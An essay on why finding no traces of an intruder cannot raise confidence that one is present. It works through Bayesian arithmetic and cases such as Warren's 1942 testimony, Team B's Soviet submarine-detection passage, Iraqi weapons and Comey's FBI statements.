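# Reading the absence of detected intrusions as evidence of adversary skill

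## What a search that finds nothing can show

Intrusion detection is the search for people who have entered a computer network without permission. A company's own staff or an outside firm looks through logs, running programs and network traffic for traces of an intruder. Many of these searches find nothing. The ordinary explanations are that nobody broke in, or that somebody did and the search missed them. Some people in security and intelligence work go further and conclude from the lack of traces that the intruder must have been very skilled. People reasoned this way about wartime saboteurs long before computer networks existed. Some now reason this way about China, which they believe has already penetrated the American companies that build the most capable AI models.

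Suppose a manufacturer suspects that its drawings were stolen because a competitor has released a very similar part. The head of the company pays a security firm to spend three weeks examining the servers that hold the drawings, and the firm reports no sign of an intruder. She answers that anyone good enough to steal the drawings would be good enough to leave no sign, so she expected this report and is now surer than before that professionals did it.

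She is right to expect a clean report if very capable thieves were in the servers. But she should expect one even more if nobody was, so the report is some evidence against a theft. The look-alike part may still be good evidence of a theft, but the clean report cannot add to it.

### Three claims that people run together

Her answer mixes three claims:

- Nobody can rule out an intrusion.
- If there is an intruder, it is probably a skilled one.
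- There is a skilled intruder.

On nearly every network, nobody can rule out an intrusion, and a search rarely changes that. Böhme (2024) makes a related argument in *Guarantees in Security*, that we have to assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. One of his reasons is that developers learn about some of the properties a secure system needs only when an attacker exploits their absence. His examples include seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of code, for which researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof that it would keep information confidential. Four years later, other researchers published Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes, and the guarantee no longer held. Böhme also compares security tools to fishing nets and argues that some fish slips through every net. But the fact that a tool can miss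 intrusions is no evidence of how many there are, and a system can have an exploitable flaw that nobody has used to break in.

Here, a skilled intruder is one the defender's search would probably miss, and an ordinary intruder is one it would probably find. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence for a skilled intruder over an ordinary one, and it is reasonable to say so. But this comparison leaves out the possibility that there is no intruder, and the claim that any intruder is probably skilled can be true even when the network is empty.

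Only the claim that there is a skilled intruder gives a company a reason to rebuild its network, or a government a reason to accuse another government. That claim needs separate support, but often the only support offered is the other two claims.

### Bayes' rule for a null result

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for changing a probability in the light of evidence. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds:

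posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a null result, the top of that fraction depends on the detection power of the search, d, which is the probability that the search would have found the intruder, had one been there. An intruder who is present escapes with probability 1 − d. If nobody is there, and the search raises no false alarms, it finds nothing with probability 1. So:

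odds of "intruder" against "no intruder" after a null result = odds before × (1 − d)

If a search with 80% power finds nothing, the odds that an intruder is present fall to a fifth of what they were. A search with 10% power cuts them by a tenth, and one with no power leaves them unchanged. Finding nothing can never raise the odds, because a search of a network with no intruder always finds nothing, and even the most skilled intruder can't make that result more likely.

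Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in his essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, using Earl Warren's 1942 testimony that a lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was itself ominous. The essay distinguishes evidence from proof. Failing to find proof of a claim doesn't disprove it, but if seeing something would raise the claim's probability, then not seeing it must lower that probability, perhaps by very little.

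Real searches do raise false alarms. If a search flags a clean network with probability f, the factor becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f), so 80% power with 20% false alarms gives 0.25 instead of 0.2. A null result would raise the odds only if f exceeded d, meaning that the search raised the alarm more often on clean networks than on penetrated ones. This might happen if an intruder switched off the monitoring and left the network quieter than a normal one. But investigators who notice the quiet, or a gap in the logs, should weigh it as a finding. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the general point, in his work on absence of evidence, that people who fail to observe one thing have often observed something else, and should reason from the fuller description of what they observed.

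### A worked example

Suppose that before a search, investigators estimate a 70% chance that there is no intruder, a 20% chance of an ordinary intruder and a 10% chance of a skilled one. For simplicity, they assume there is at most one intruder. The search would find an ordinary intruder 80% of the time and a skilled one 10% of the time. It raises no false alarms, and in this case it finds nothing.

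| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a null result | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intruder | 70% | 100% | 0.70 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary intruder | 20% | 20% | 0.04 | 4.8% |
| Skilled intruder | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 10.8% |

The products add up to 0.83, which is the overall chance that this search would find nothing. Dividing each product by 0.83 gives the posterior.

Finding nothing lowers the total chance of an intruder from 30% to 15.7% and raises the skilled intruder's share of that chance from a third to 69%. The search has therefore greatly strengthened the claim that an intruder, if there is one, is skilled, while almost halving the chance that there is one. Someone who looks only at the 69% will think the danger has grown.

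The probability of a skilled intruder has also risen, from 10% to 10.8%, but this does little to vindicate the head of the company. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, the roughly 15 points lost by "ordinary intruder" had to go to the other two hypotheses. "No intruder" gained 14.3 and "skilled intruder" gained 0.8. A hypothesis gains whenever it makes the null result more probable (here 90%) than the average over all the hypotheses does (83%). Relative to "no intruder", the skilled intruder has become less likely. The odds were 0.143 before the search (10 to 70) and are 0.129 after it, a reduction by exactly the factor of 0.9 that the rule requires.

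The gain does not last either. If a second search of the same power, independent of the first, also finds nothing, the probability of a skilled intruder drops to 10.3% and that of no intruder rises to 88.7%. After a third such search, the figures are 9.4% and 90.4%. By then the ordinary intruder has almost no probability left to be redistributed.

### How the claim becomes unfalsifiable

This reasoning assumes that the investigators settle on a detection power and keep to it. A claim becomes unfalsifiable when its holder lets no possible observation count against it, and the easiest way to do that is to lower the detection power after each null result. The firm finds nothing on the servers, so the thieves must have hidden in the firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine. A second firm finds nothing in the firmware, so the thieves must have removed their tools before it arrived.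 Each time, the claim's holder decides in retrospect that a search that was supposed to have a fair chance of success had hardly any. The factor that would have been 0.4 becomes 0.9, then 0.99, and null results barely change the odds.

Some lowering of the estimated detection power is legitimate after a search finds nothing, so unjustified lowering can be hard to spot. In the worked example, the detection power, averaged over the two kinds of intruder, was 57% before the search. Afterwards it is 32%, because any intruder who remains is more probably a skilled one, and the investigators should expect less from a second search of the same kind. The same null result also lowers the chance that there is an intruder. It is a mistake to apply the 32% to the search that has already taken place. Doing so counts one null result twice and gives a 22.7% chance of an intruder instead of 15.7%. Lowering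 the power further would move that chance back towards the original 30%.

Even then, the probability of an intruder rises no higher than 30%. Whatever the search's detection power, finding nothing cannot justify more confidence that there is an intruder than there was before the search.

A search with low power can still provide some evidence when it finds nothing. Suppose investigators run ten independent searches, each with a 10% chance of finding a skilled intruder. If one is present, the probability that all ten miss is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The odds of a skilled intruder against none, 1 to 7 at the start of the worked example, would then fall to about 1 to 20. So even someone who believes that a skilled intruder would probably escape any single search should change her mind about whether one is present after enough searches find nothing.

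The result depends heavily on whether the searches are independent. Suppose the 10% means that one skilled intruder in ten uses a program that the company's scanner recognises. The first run finds that intruder and nine more runs find nobody else, so ten null results leave a factor of 0.9, the same as one null result. If instead half of all skilled intruders are invisible to the scanner and each run has a 20% chance of finding each of the others, the average power is still 10%, but ten null results leave a factor of 0.55. Repeated searches with the same tools share the same blind spots. Searches are closer to independent when they rely on different kinds of trace, as when one team reads network traffic and another plants false documents and monitors who opens them.

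It also helps to break detection power into steps. An intruder has to leave a trace, the trace has to survive until somebody looks, the investigators have to look in the right place, and someone has to recognise what is there. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before, are 90%, 50%, 80% and 70%, the search has a power of about 25%, even though three of the four chances are at least 70%. In this example the weakest step is the survival of the trace, which the company could improve by keeping its logs for longer.

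*The epistemology of absence-based inference* discusses Sanford Goldberg's account of when people can safely conclude that something is not so because they have not heard of it. His condition is "epistemic coverage", which roughly means that, for most matters of the kind in question, a person who relies on a source will have evidence of a thing if and only if it is true. In the terms used here, that is high detection power with few false alarms. Companies can measure something like it by hiring testers to break in. Without measurements, estimates of a search's power against a skilled intruder are largely opinion, and honest people can differ widely.

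### Conservation of expected evidence

The head of the company could have caught her mistake before the search began, by asking what each possible result would do to her belief. Yudkowsky calls the rule that governs this "conservation of expected evidence". If H is the claim that there is an intruder, then:

P(H) = P(H | something found) × P(something found) + P(H | nothing found) × P(nothing found)

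The prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result. In the worked example, the search had a 17% chance of finding an intruder, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and an 83% chance of finding nothing, which lowered it to 15.7%. The weighted average is 30%, the investigators' prior. If finding an intruder would make them more confident that one was present, finding nothing must make them less confident, and the adversary's skill affects only the size of that decrease.

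The same calculation applies to the small rise in the probability of a skilled intruder. If the search had caught someone, that person would have been an ordinary intruder 16 times out of 17, and the probability of a skilled one would have dropped from 10% to 5.9%. So anyone who considers a skilled intruder more likely after a null result should have been ready to consider one less likely after a capture. Someone who would instead have concluded from a capture that the better intruders must still be inside is breaking the rule.

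Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described the pattern in 1631. Accusers took a woman's fear as proof of her guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, because witches were said to put on a bold front. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one of these arguments, and either might have sounded reasonable by itself. This is a good reason to write down, before a search, what each result will be evidence of.

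### Sober on absence of evidence

Conservation of expected evidence applies to people who assign a prior to the claim, and a prior for "state hackers are in this network" can be little better than a guess. Sober's treatment does not need a prior. He tests the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" against the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

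His main example is fossils. If finding a fossil midway in form between two living species favours the hypothesis that they had a common ancestor, then failing to find one has to favour separate ancestry. It may do so only slightly, since few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is generally false, but a weaker version, that it is usually not *much* evidence of absence, is often right. The same reasoning applies to skilled intruders. If a search has a 10% chance of detecting an intruder who is present, finding one settles the matter, while finding none lowers the odds that one is present by only a tenth.

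The slogan is literally true when a search has no power to detect its target. Sober also discusses this case, using an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. If a net lets through every fish shorter than ten inches, the catch is not evidence either way about whether the lake holds such fish. Someone who believes that a company's search had no power to detect Chinese state intruders should therefore hold the same opinion after the search as before. Any confidence she has must come from elsewhere, such as what those intruders have done to other companies, or stolen material that has turned up.

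### Herley's asymmetry

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, uses the impossibility of ruling out an attack to criticize his own field. People can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it may still fail tomorrow. Herley has used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show the password is safe.

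From this Herley concludes that nobody can refute the claim that a security measure is *necessary*. Refuting it would take a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can ever identify a system as secure. The claim that a measure is *sufficient*, however, can be refuted by one successful attack on a system that has it. New attacks can therefore always justify adding a defence, but nothing can justify removing one. His favourite example is the advice to give every account its own random password. A person with a hundred accounts who followed it would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π.

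If a comparison of people who use a security measure with people who don't shows no difference, Herley notes that a defender can still explain the result away. The measure may help only in certain circumstances, as lifeboats help only when a ship is in trouble. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. The attack may also be so rare that a fair test would need millions of users over several years, as it would if one user in a million were hit each year. These reasons are sensible, but a defender who can always use one of them will never give up a measure. Herley's partial remedy is to state beforehand the definite conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. He considers "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" too vague, because nobody can ever show that an attacker was motivated enough. Defining an intruder as skilled enough to escape whatever search has just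 failed creates the same problem.

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the older example of the claim that "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge". Every Scotsman who goes without sugar is taken to confirm the claim, and any who takes sugar is said not to be a true Scotsman. Likewise, no capture can count against the claim that "no truly skilled intruder gets caught", because any intruder who is caught is then classed as not truly skilled.

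Herley's result does not apply unchanged to hidden intruders. His asymmetry concerns the open-ended future, and he makes an exception for claims that name a time interval. "Someone was copying files from these servers between January and March" names both an interval and a place. By April it is either true or false, and a powerful search that finds nothing can make it very improbable. This makes a claimed intrusion easier to test than a claim about security in general, but hidden intrusions also raise a difficulty. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and he remarks that without this assumption every claim about outcomes would be unfalsifiable. People notice when their bank account is emptied, but they may not notice when their files are copied, since they still have the originals.

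### Replies to Herley

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), called the argument "both true and not true". He accepted it for cryptography, where the most anyone can say for a cipher is that many clever people have spent many hours trying and failing to break it. That is also a null result, and it is useful evidence because cryptographers have some idea of how good the searchers were. But Schneier said people can still estimate what different measures cost and achieve, and choose between them, even if the work is often more art than science. Herley agreed in the comments, and said the trouble starts when people let the possibility of a sufficiently motivated attacker override the lack of any measured improvement. Another reader objected that some programming languages do guarantee the absence of a whole class of flaws. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling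 specialist, answered that such a guarantee is falsifiable, whereas "no programming language is secure" is not, and that Herley was arguing only against the latter.

A deeper objection is that falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory rule something out, is the wrong test. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) raise this objection against Herley and van Oorschot in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They argue that philosophers of science have largely moved on from Popper since Thomas Kuhn's work of 1962, and that Popper offers no help with designing reliable observations, which they think matters more than whether a claim is falsifiable. They also deny that refuting evidence is always decisive, because that would require claims to have a strict logical form that useful statements in biology and sociology lack. They instead recommend structured observation,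 which includes case studies as well as experiments, and explanations that set out the mechanism at work. Herley and van Oorschot had already conceded part of this, calling it simplistic to treat falsification as the final word and noting that Popper changed his mind about whether natural selection was testable.

The objection succeeds against anyone who demands that a single search refute a claimed intrusion. No search with less than 100% power can do that, and in the worked example a 15.7% chance of an intruder remains. But the case against treating a null result as a sign of skill requires only that some observation could make the claim less probable, even slightly. That is a much weaker demand than refutation, so the case doesn't depend on Popper. Spring and colleagues' preference for mechanisms even supports it, because someone who explains how the thieves got in, what they took and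 how they sent it out has also indicated where traces should be. Investigators can then estimate the chance of finding them.

In the interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley (2017) advises people to ask themselves what it would take to convince them that they are wrong. The head of the manufacturing company might answer that she would be less sure of the theft if a second firm examined a complete year of network records and could explain every large transfer. That would be a reasonable answer, and she could commission the search. If she can't think of any search that would make her less sure by finding nothing, the first firm's three weeks on her servers could only have confirmed what she already thought.

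## Missing saboteurs, a missing submarine detector and missing Iraqi weapons

In February 1942, about ten weeks after the United States went to war with Japan, the attorney general of California gave a congressional committee much the same answer that the head of the manufacturing company gave her security firm. The Tolan Committee was hearing witnesses in San Francisco about the removal of people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, where nobody had reported any sabotage.

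### Saboteurs on the West Coast

The attorney general was Earl Warren, whose testimony Yudkowsky uses as his example. Warren told the committee that many people took the quiet to mean that the enemy had planned no sabotage for California. In the record of the hearings, *National Defense Migration*, he called the quiet "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He said it convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that the enemy had timed the sabotage for a later date, as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor. When the chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal their plans now, Warren agreed that a few scattered acts would put Californians on the alert and spoil the real operation.

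Warren was right that a quiet winter could not rule out a disciplined network, since saboteurs with orders to wait would do nothing before the chosen day. But California would have been just as quiet with no network in it, so the quiet did not change the odds of a waiting network relative to no network. It was evidence against saboteurs who would have acted on their own, which made it more likely that any saboteurs in the state were disciplined. Warren mistakenly became surer that there were saboteurs at all.

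The quiet may even have been evidence against a large network, because some of its members might have acted too early. Lieutenant Commander K. D. Ringle of Naval Intelligence estimated in January 1942 that about 3% of the ethnic Japanese in the United States, some 3,500 people, could act as saboteurs or spies. Suppose all of them intended to, and each had one chance in a thousand of acting too early during those ten weeks. If they decided independently, the probability that none of them acted early is only 3%. Warren would probably have denied that they decided independently. He described Japanese associations with overlapping directors and members, which he thought could control what individuals did. One order to wait might have held everybody back, and in that case the quiet is not evidence either way.

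Warren also gave no date. He spoke of "an invisible deadline" and said nobody knew when it would come, so another quiet month could never count against his claim.

Warren also offered other kinds of evidence. At his request, district attorneys had mapped the land that Japanese people owned, occupied or controlled. He said that every airfield, bridge and power line in the Santa Maria Valley had Japanese neighbours, while the equally fertile Santa Ynez Valley, which had no strategic installations, had no Japanese residents. This was relevant evidence, because a plot to occupy such places would make the pattern more likely. But the maps marked only Japanese holdings, so the committee could not see how many other farmers lived as close to the same bridges. One congressman asked whether people might have bought land near aircraft factories as a shrewd investment. Warren said that could be, then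 said he was inclined to doubt it.

Warren also found it suspicious that Japanese residents had not reported subversion to local officials. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese person had ever given them information about subversive activities, and all of them said no. Warren found this "almost unbelievable", since Germans and Italians often came forward. Yet he had told the committee minutes earlier that local officers were under instructions not to investigate subversion and to pass whatever they heard to the FBI, so informants had little reason to approach them. Ringle did have informants, an effective network among the Nisei, the American-born children of Japanese immigrants, and he shared it with the FBI. When he wanted the membership list of an ultra-patriotic Japanese society, he had the society's original books for the western half of the country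 three days later.

### The test in Hawaii

Japan's attack on Hawaii on 7 December had already tested the idea that saboteurs were waiting for an attack. Warren and the chairman agreed that sabotage would coincide with a Japanese attack, and Hawaii had a large Japanese population. Yet Robert Shivers, who ran the FBI's office there, testified in secret hearings that there had been no sabotage during the raid. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for President Roosevelt, correctly concluded: "An attack is the proof of the pudding." Unlike the quiet in California, the absence of sabotage in Hawaii was real evidence against a waiting network, because such a network should have acted during the attack.

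Warren and the committee had heard the opposite. Frank Knox, the secretary of the navy, returned from Hawaii in December and told the press that a fifth column, or enemy sympathisers working from within, had done very effective work there. Nobody has established what he based this on. His official report, a day later, did not mention a fifth column, but the government did not promptly correct the story. A federal commission on wartime internment later traced the argument from silence partly to this error. According to its account, which the National Park Service has put online, the belief that saboteurs had helped the raid on Hawaii does much to explain why congressmen thought others on the mainland were waiting their turn.

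This partly excuses Warren. Anyone who believed Knox's story had reason to give a waiting network a fairly high prior, but the quiet in California added nothing to that reason. Reported sabotage in one place and a lack of sabotage in another thus both counted as signs of danger, the pattern Spee had described in the witch trials.

### General DeWitt's recommendation

On 14 February 1942, Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army's defence of the West Coast, asked the secretary of war for the power to exclude people of Japanese descent. He wrote that "indications" showed they were organised and ready for concerted action. The commission reviewed his reasoning forty years later, in a chapter available as the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*. It concluded that his best argument that they were ready was that no sabotage had happened yet, and that it would be hard to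 concoct a "less professional piece of military reasoning".

DeWitt's staff were unlikely to have overlooked much. A general who served under him wrote in his diary that headquarters believed every rumour. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, mocked the army for reporting sabotaged power lines where cattle had been scratching their backs on the wires, and "arrows of fire" where a farmer was burning brush. Officials of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who monitored radio broadcasts, found that the army and navy were reporting each other's transmissions as Japanese. After so many false alarms, another alarm from this headquarters would have been weak evidence of sabotage. But because the staff were so eager to find sabotage, their admission that there was none was good evidence about the past ten weeks, although it could not show what anyone was planning.

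DeWitt's headquarters, the Western Defense Command, relied on supposed observations in its later justification, *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*. These included hundreds of reports a night of signal lights, intercepted radio transmissions, and submarine attacks on nearly every ship that left a West Coast port in the first weeks of the war. Sound reports would have been far better evidence than silence, since signals from shore to submarine are much more likely if there are agents on the shore, but these reports were not sound. Edward Ennis, who ran the Justice Department's unit for enemy aliens, complained in a memorandum of "numerous false statements" in the army's account, including the claim of radio communication with submarines. U.S. Attorney General Biddle (1944) told a cabinet colleague in *Memo from Francis Biddle to Harold Ickes on DeWitt's Final Report*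 that the FCC had refuted parts of the report.

The *Final Report* also contains Warren's passage about Santa Barbara County, with its two contrasting valleys, almost word for word. The general's account therefore doesn't independently confirm the attorney general's, because both rely on the same maps.

Even good evidence that a hidden network existed would not have shown who belonged to it. Irving Mayfield, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, pointed out that Japan might use only agents who were not ethnic Japanese, because Americans would suspect those who were. Ringle and Hoover had evidence that Japan did use white agents for espionage. Mainland courts convicted few people as illegal agents of Japan, and most of them were not of Japanese descent. None of the intelligence sources the commission reviewed had recommended mass exclusion.

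The government nonetheless ordered more than 100,000 people to leave their homes. The commission found that officials had conceded at every point that they had no evidence of sabotage, espionage or fifth-column work by people of Japanese descent on the West Coast in February 1942. It accepted that an undiscovered spy ring may always exist, but criticised DeWitt for offering no sound reason to believe that one did. The removal also made a further test impossible, because if the coast stayed quiet afterwards, supporters of the exclusion could credit the exclusion.

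### Team B and the missing submarine detector

Warren and DeWitt were looking for saboteurs who might be waiting. In 1976 a group of American analysts known as Team B had no evidence of a weapon system that they thought the Soviet Union should have finished by then. They were writing an alternative to the official National Intelligence Estimates as part of an experiment in competitive analysis. Their report, which the CIA has since declassified, contains a short passage on how the Soviet navy might find American submarines carrying nuclear missiles. These submarines could survive a surprise attack only if the Soviets didn't know where they were.

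Navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. Non-acoustic methods look for other traces, such as a wake, a disturbance in the earth's magnetic field or a change in the surface of the sea that radar can pick up. The official estimate for 1975 had concluded that the Soviets had "little potential" for detecting and tracking submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years. Team B thought this far too confident. It argued in steps:

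- Destroying the American submarines was one of the highest Soviet priorities.
- The Soviets had been working on the problem since the late 1950s.
- They knew they were behind in acoustic methods, and in the mid-1960s they made a major commitment to non-acoustic research.
- Their spending on the research had risen significantly over the past ten years.

These were reasons to expect a detector, but American intelligence had not seen one in service. Team B wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It thought this could mean that the Soviets had in fact deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more in the next few years. It used this possibility to argue that nobody should forecast ten years without Soviet success.

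The absence could also have meant that the methods didn't work well enough. A state can want something badly, spend heavily on it for a decade and still fail because the problem is too hard. The absence is puzzling only to someone who expects effort to produce a working detector, and it should make her less sure of that expectation. Team B's own example of a breakthrough was an airborne magnetic detector whose range had doubled "to a mile or more". The longer range would help an aircraft crew that already knew roughly where a submarine was, but it would help much less with searching an ocean, the part of the problem on which the official estimate was most pessimistic.

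Suppose the evidence of Soviet effort justified a 40% chance that a detector was in service, and that American intelligence had a 60% chance of noticing one. Seeing none would reduce the 40% to 21%. If American intelligence had only a 10% chance of noticing, the 40% would fall only to 37.5%. So someone who thought American intelligence would probably miss a detector could reasonably go on suspecting a hidden deployment almost as much as before, but would have no reason to suspect it more.

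Team B did hold such an opinion, though its account of the evidence seems inconsistent. It denied that there was a shortage of information on the Soviet research and pointed to a substantial body of intelligence collected since the mid-1960s, but it also called the research something "of which we have so incomplete an understanding". Both statements can be true if the Americans had the evidence in their files but did not recognize what it meant. Team B said roughly this, blaming a limited ability to understand and assess the material. But the argument depends on how likely analysts were to miss a system at sea, as opposed to one in a laboratory, and Team B did not estimate that.

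The passage is more careful than DeWitt's recommendation. Team B wrote "could be", asked for a thorough review of evidence that the navy kept under strict control, and admitted that nobody could forecast how far the Soviets would succeed until that review was done. It concluded only that the probability of success was "not zero, as the current NIE implies". The probability was surely above zero, but this was a poor rebuttal because the official estimate had put Soviet potential at "little", not zero.

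Team B still has defenders. The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing several bad habits in the CIA's work, including mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. The criticism seems partly fair here. According to the official estimates, American work on non-acoustic detection was not extensive, and analysts whose own side had neglected a method might well underrate it. That is a good reason to raise the prior probability that the Soviets had such a detector, and perhaps to lower the estimated chance that American intelligence would recognise one.

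Later evidence partly supports both Team B and the official estimate. The GeoGarage (2017) blog describes SOKS, a device that Soviet attack submarines carried to detect the wakes of other submarines. According to the blog, the Soviets developed it because their primitive electronics made sonar hard to get working, so they had taken a path that the Americans had not. If any boat had the device by December 1976, Team B was literally right that "some operational non-acoustic systems" were in service. But the official estimate was about finding missile submarines across the open ocean, on a scale that would threaten the whole force, and an attack submarine could carry a wake detector without being able to do that. GeoGarage also quotes a 1974 American intelligence report that judged non-acoustic methods unlikely to detect submarines at long range, a judgment compatible with the existence of SOKS.

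Even if SOKS was in service by then, Team B would have reached a true conclusion by a bad argument. The CIA seems to have been more restrained about an even stranger method, detecting a submarine by the antineutrinos from its reactor, which are hard to detect because they pass through almost everything. According to Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), the agency had no evidence that the Soviets were using such a system but did not rule it out.

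### Iraqi weapons and the inspections

American analysts who judged in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes had better evidence than Knox's story, because Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991. When they later found less evidence than they expected, they attributed the shortfall to Iraqi denial and deception. Searchers did not find the weapons after the 2003 invasion. A Senate committee examined the analysts' explanation in 2004, as did the Silberman-Robb commission in 2005.

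The precedent justified two adjustments. Analysts could raise their estimate of the probability that Iraq would try again, and lower their estimate of how likely their searches were to detect it. After making both adjustments, an analyst who saw very little could reasonably remain as suspicious as before, but not become more suspicious. It also matters how analysts knew about the deception. Evidence that people had cleared out a building the night before a visit would be a finding, like a gap in a company's logs. If analysts inferred the deception from having found nothing, their only evidence was the null result.

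The United Nations inspections of 2002 and 2003 were a different kind of search because inspectors visited sites that intelligence had named. A tip about a particular building is easier to test than a belief that there are weapons somewhere in a large country. How much the visits should have lowered an analyst's estimate depends mostly on whether they were independent. If, to use invented numbers, she was 80% sure of a hidden programme and thought each visit had a 30% chance of finding part of it if it existed, ten independent visits that found nothing should have lowered her estimate to about 10%. But the tips might all have come from one bad source, or Iraq might have moved everything before the inspectors arrived. If she thought there was a 40% chance that no visit could succeed for one of these reasons, the same ten visits should have lowered her estimate only to about 63%.

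Even the smaller drop is a large change for a government deciding whether to go to war, and it doesn't account for doubts about the source. An empty building is evidence against the source who named it, and if the original 80% relied partly on that source, it was too high as well. An analyst could answer that the source was right and the Iraqis emptied the building before the inspectors arrived. That may happen, and she should allow for it when she estimates the chance that a visit will succeed. She has to make that estimate before the inspectors leave, because whoever sends them to a particular building presumably thinks they might find something there.

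## Two FBI statements: companies that "don't know" they were hacked, and a private email server

James Comey, who became director of the FBI in 2013, spoke publicly about undetected intrusions twice. In 2014 he said that every big American company had been hacked, whether or not it knew. In 2016 he said that his investigators had found no direct evidence of a break-in on a private email server, but that they would have been unlikely to find such evidence even if one had occurred. Many people took the careful 2016 statement to mean much the same as the careless 2014 one.

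### "Two kinds of big companies"

In Pelley's (2014) interview, *FBI director on threat of ISIS, cybercrime*, Comey told CBS that the United States had two kinds of big companies: those that had been hacked by the Chinese and "those who don't know they've been hacked by the ...". Saying that someone doesn't know it is raining implies that it is raining, and Comey's remark likewise implies that Chinese hackers have broken into both kinds of company. If he had said that the second kind didn't know *whether* anyone had broken in, he would have been right about nearly all of them, because a company can hardly ever rule out an intrusion.

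The remark leaves out companies that Chinese hackers have not broken into. A company that finds the hackers in its network counts as one that knows it was hacked, and a company that finds nothing, even after an excellent search, counts as one that was hacked and doesn't know it.

An earlier version of Comey's formula appeared in August 2011 in *Revealed: Operation Shady RAT*, by Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company McAfee. The report described intruders who had been stealing documents for about five years. McAfee had gained access to a server the intruders used to control their programs, and identified more than 70 victims from its logs. Alperovitch divided the companies in the Fortune Global 2000 into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know".

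The logs were good evidence that the intruders had broken into many organisations. But an intruder's server records only the organisations he got into, so its logs can't show how many he never entered. Alperovitch exempted only organisations with nothing worth stealing, which makes it easy to explain away any company that seems to have escaped. With "yet", he also predicted a discovery without saying when, much as Warren predicted sabotage on a date nobody knew.

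Robert Mueller, Comey's predecessor at the FBI, told a security conference in March 2012 that there were only two types of companies, those that had been hacked and those that would be. This version allows for a company that is free of intruders today. But it sets no deadline, so no number of years without a detected intrusion can refute it. Herley found the same defect in claims about insecurity in general.

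When CBS asked whether the Chinese were really that good, Comey answered, "Actually, not that good." He compared them to a drunk burglar who kicks in the front door and knocks over a vase on his way out with the television. He thought they succeeded because they were prolific, so he was not inferring great skill from the absence of traces. But his comparison makes the formula harder to defend, because a company that looks carefully should have a good chance of noticing such a clumsy intruder. Finding nothing is then stronger evidence that there was no break-in than it would be with a stealthier intruder. Comey's second kind of company, the one that doesn't know it was hacked, makes most sense as one that has never looked.

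The formula also depends on what "hacked" means. A company with 100,000 employees has probably had an intruder on at least one of its laptops, and in that weak sense Comey may have been nearly right about big companies. But the intruder need not have been Chinese or have reached the company's trade secrets. The Independent's report, Tadeo (2014), *FBI's James Comey accuses China of hacking into every major American company*, turned the remark into an accusation that China had hacked every large American company.

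### What the FBI could have found on Clinton's servers

Hillary Clinton used a private email server for her official work as secretary of state from 2009 to 2013. The FBI investigated whether she had mishandled classified information and whether a foreign power or other hostile actors had broken into the server. Comey announced the results on 5 July 2016, shortly before she became the Democratic candidate for president.

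*Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey on the Investigation* (Comey, 2016) reports that the FBI found no "direct evidence" that anyone had successfully hacked Hillary Clinton's email domain. It adds that, given the nature of the system and of the actors potentially involved, "we would be unlikely to see such direct evidence". The FBI would probably have found nothing even if someone had broken in. If the search had a 10% chance of revealing a break-in, an investigator who initially thought a break-in was 50% likely should have lowered that estimate only to about 47% after finding nothing.

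Comey gave separate reasons for concluding that it was "possible" that hostile actors had gained access to Clinton's account. Hackers had got into the commercial email accounts of people she was regularly in contact with. Many people knew about her private domain, and it was easy to discover. She had also used it extensively abroad, including in the territory of "sophisticated adversaries". These facts make a break-in more likely, whether or not the FBI found any traces.

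Comey also attributed the low detection power to both the intruders' skill and the system itself. Clinton had used several servers over four years, and her staff had retired the older ones in various ways. When they removed the email software from one server in 2013, they left millions of message fragments, which Comey compared to a huge jigsaw puzzle tipped onto the floor. The servers had no full-time security staff. Under these conditions, investigators may miss a clumsy intruder's traces as easily as a careful one's.

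Lost records weaken the null result as evidence of skill. In the earlier worked example, the null result favoured a skilled intruder over an ordinary one because the search would have found an ordinary intruder 80% of the time. If lost records had cut that 80% to 20%, the ordinary intruder would still have been almost twice as likely as the skilled one after the search. Someone who explains a lack of traces by poor records can't also treat that lack as strong evidence of a skilled intruder.

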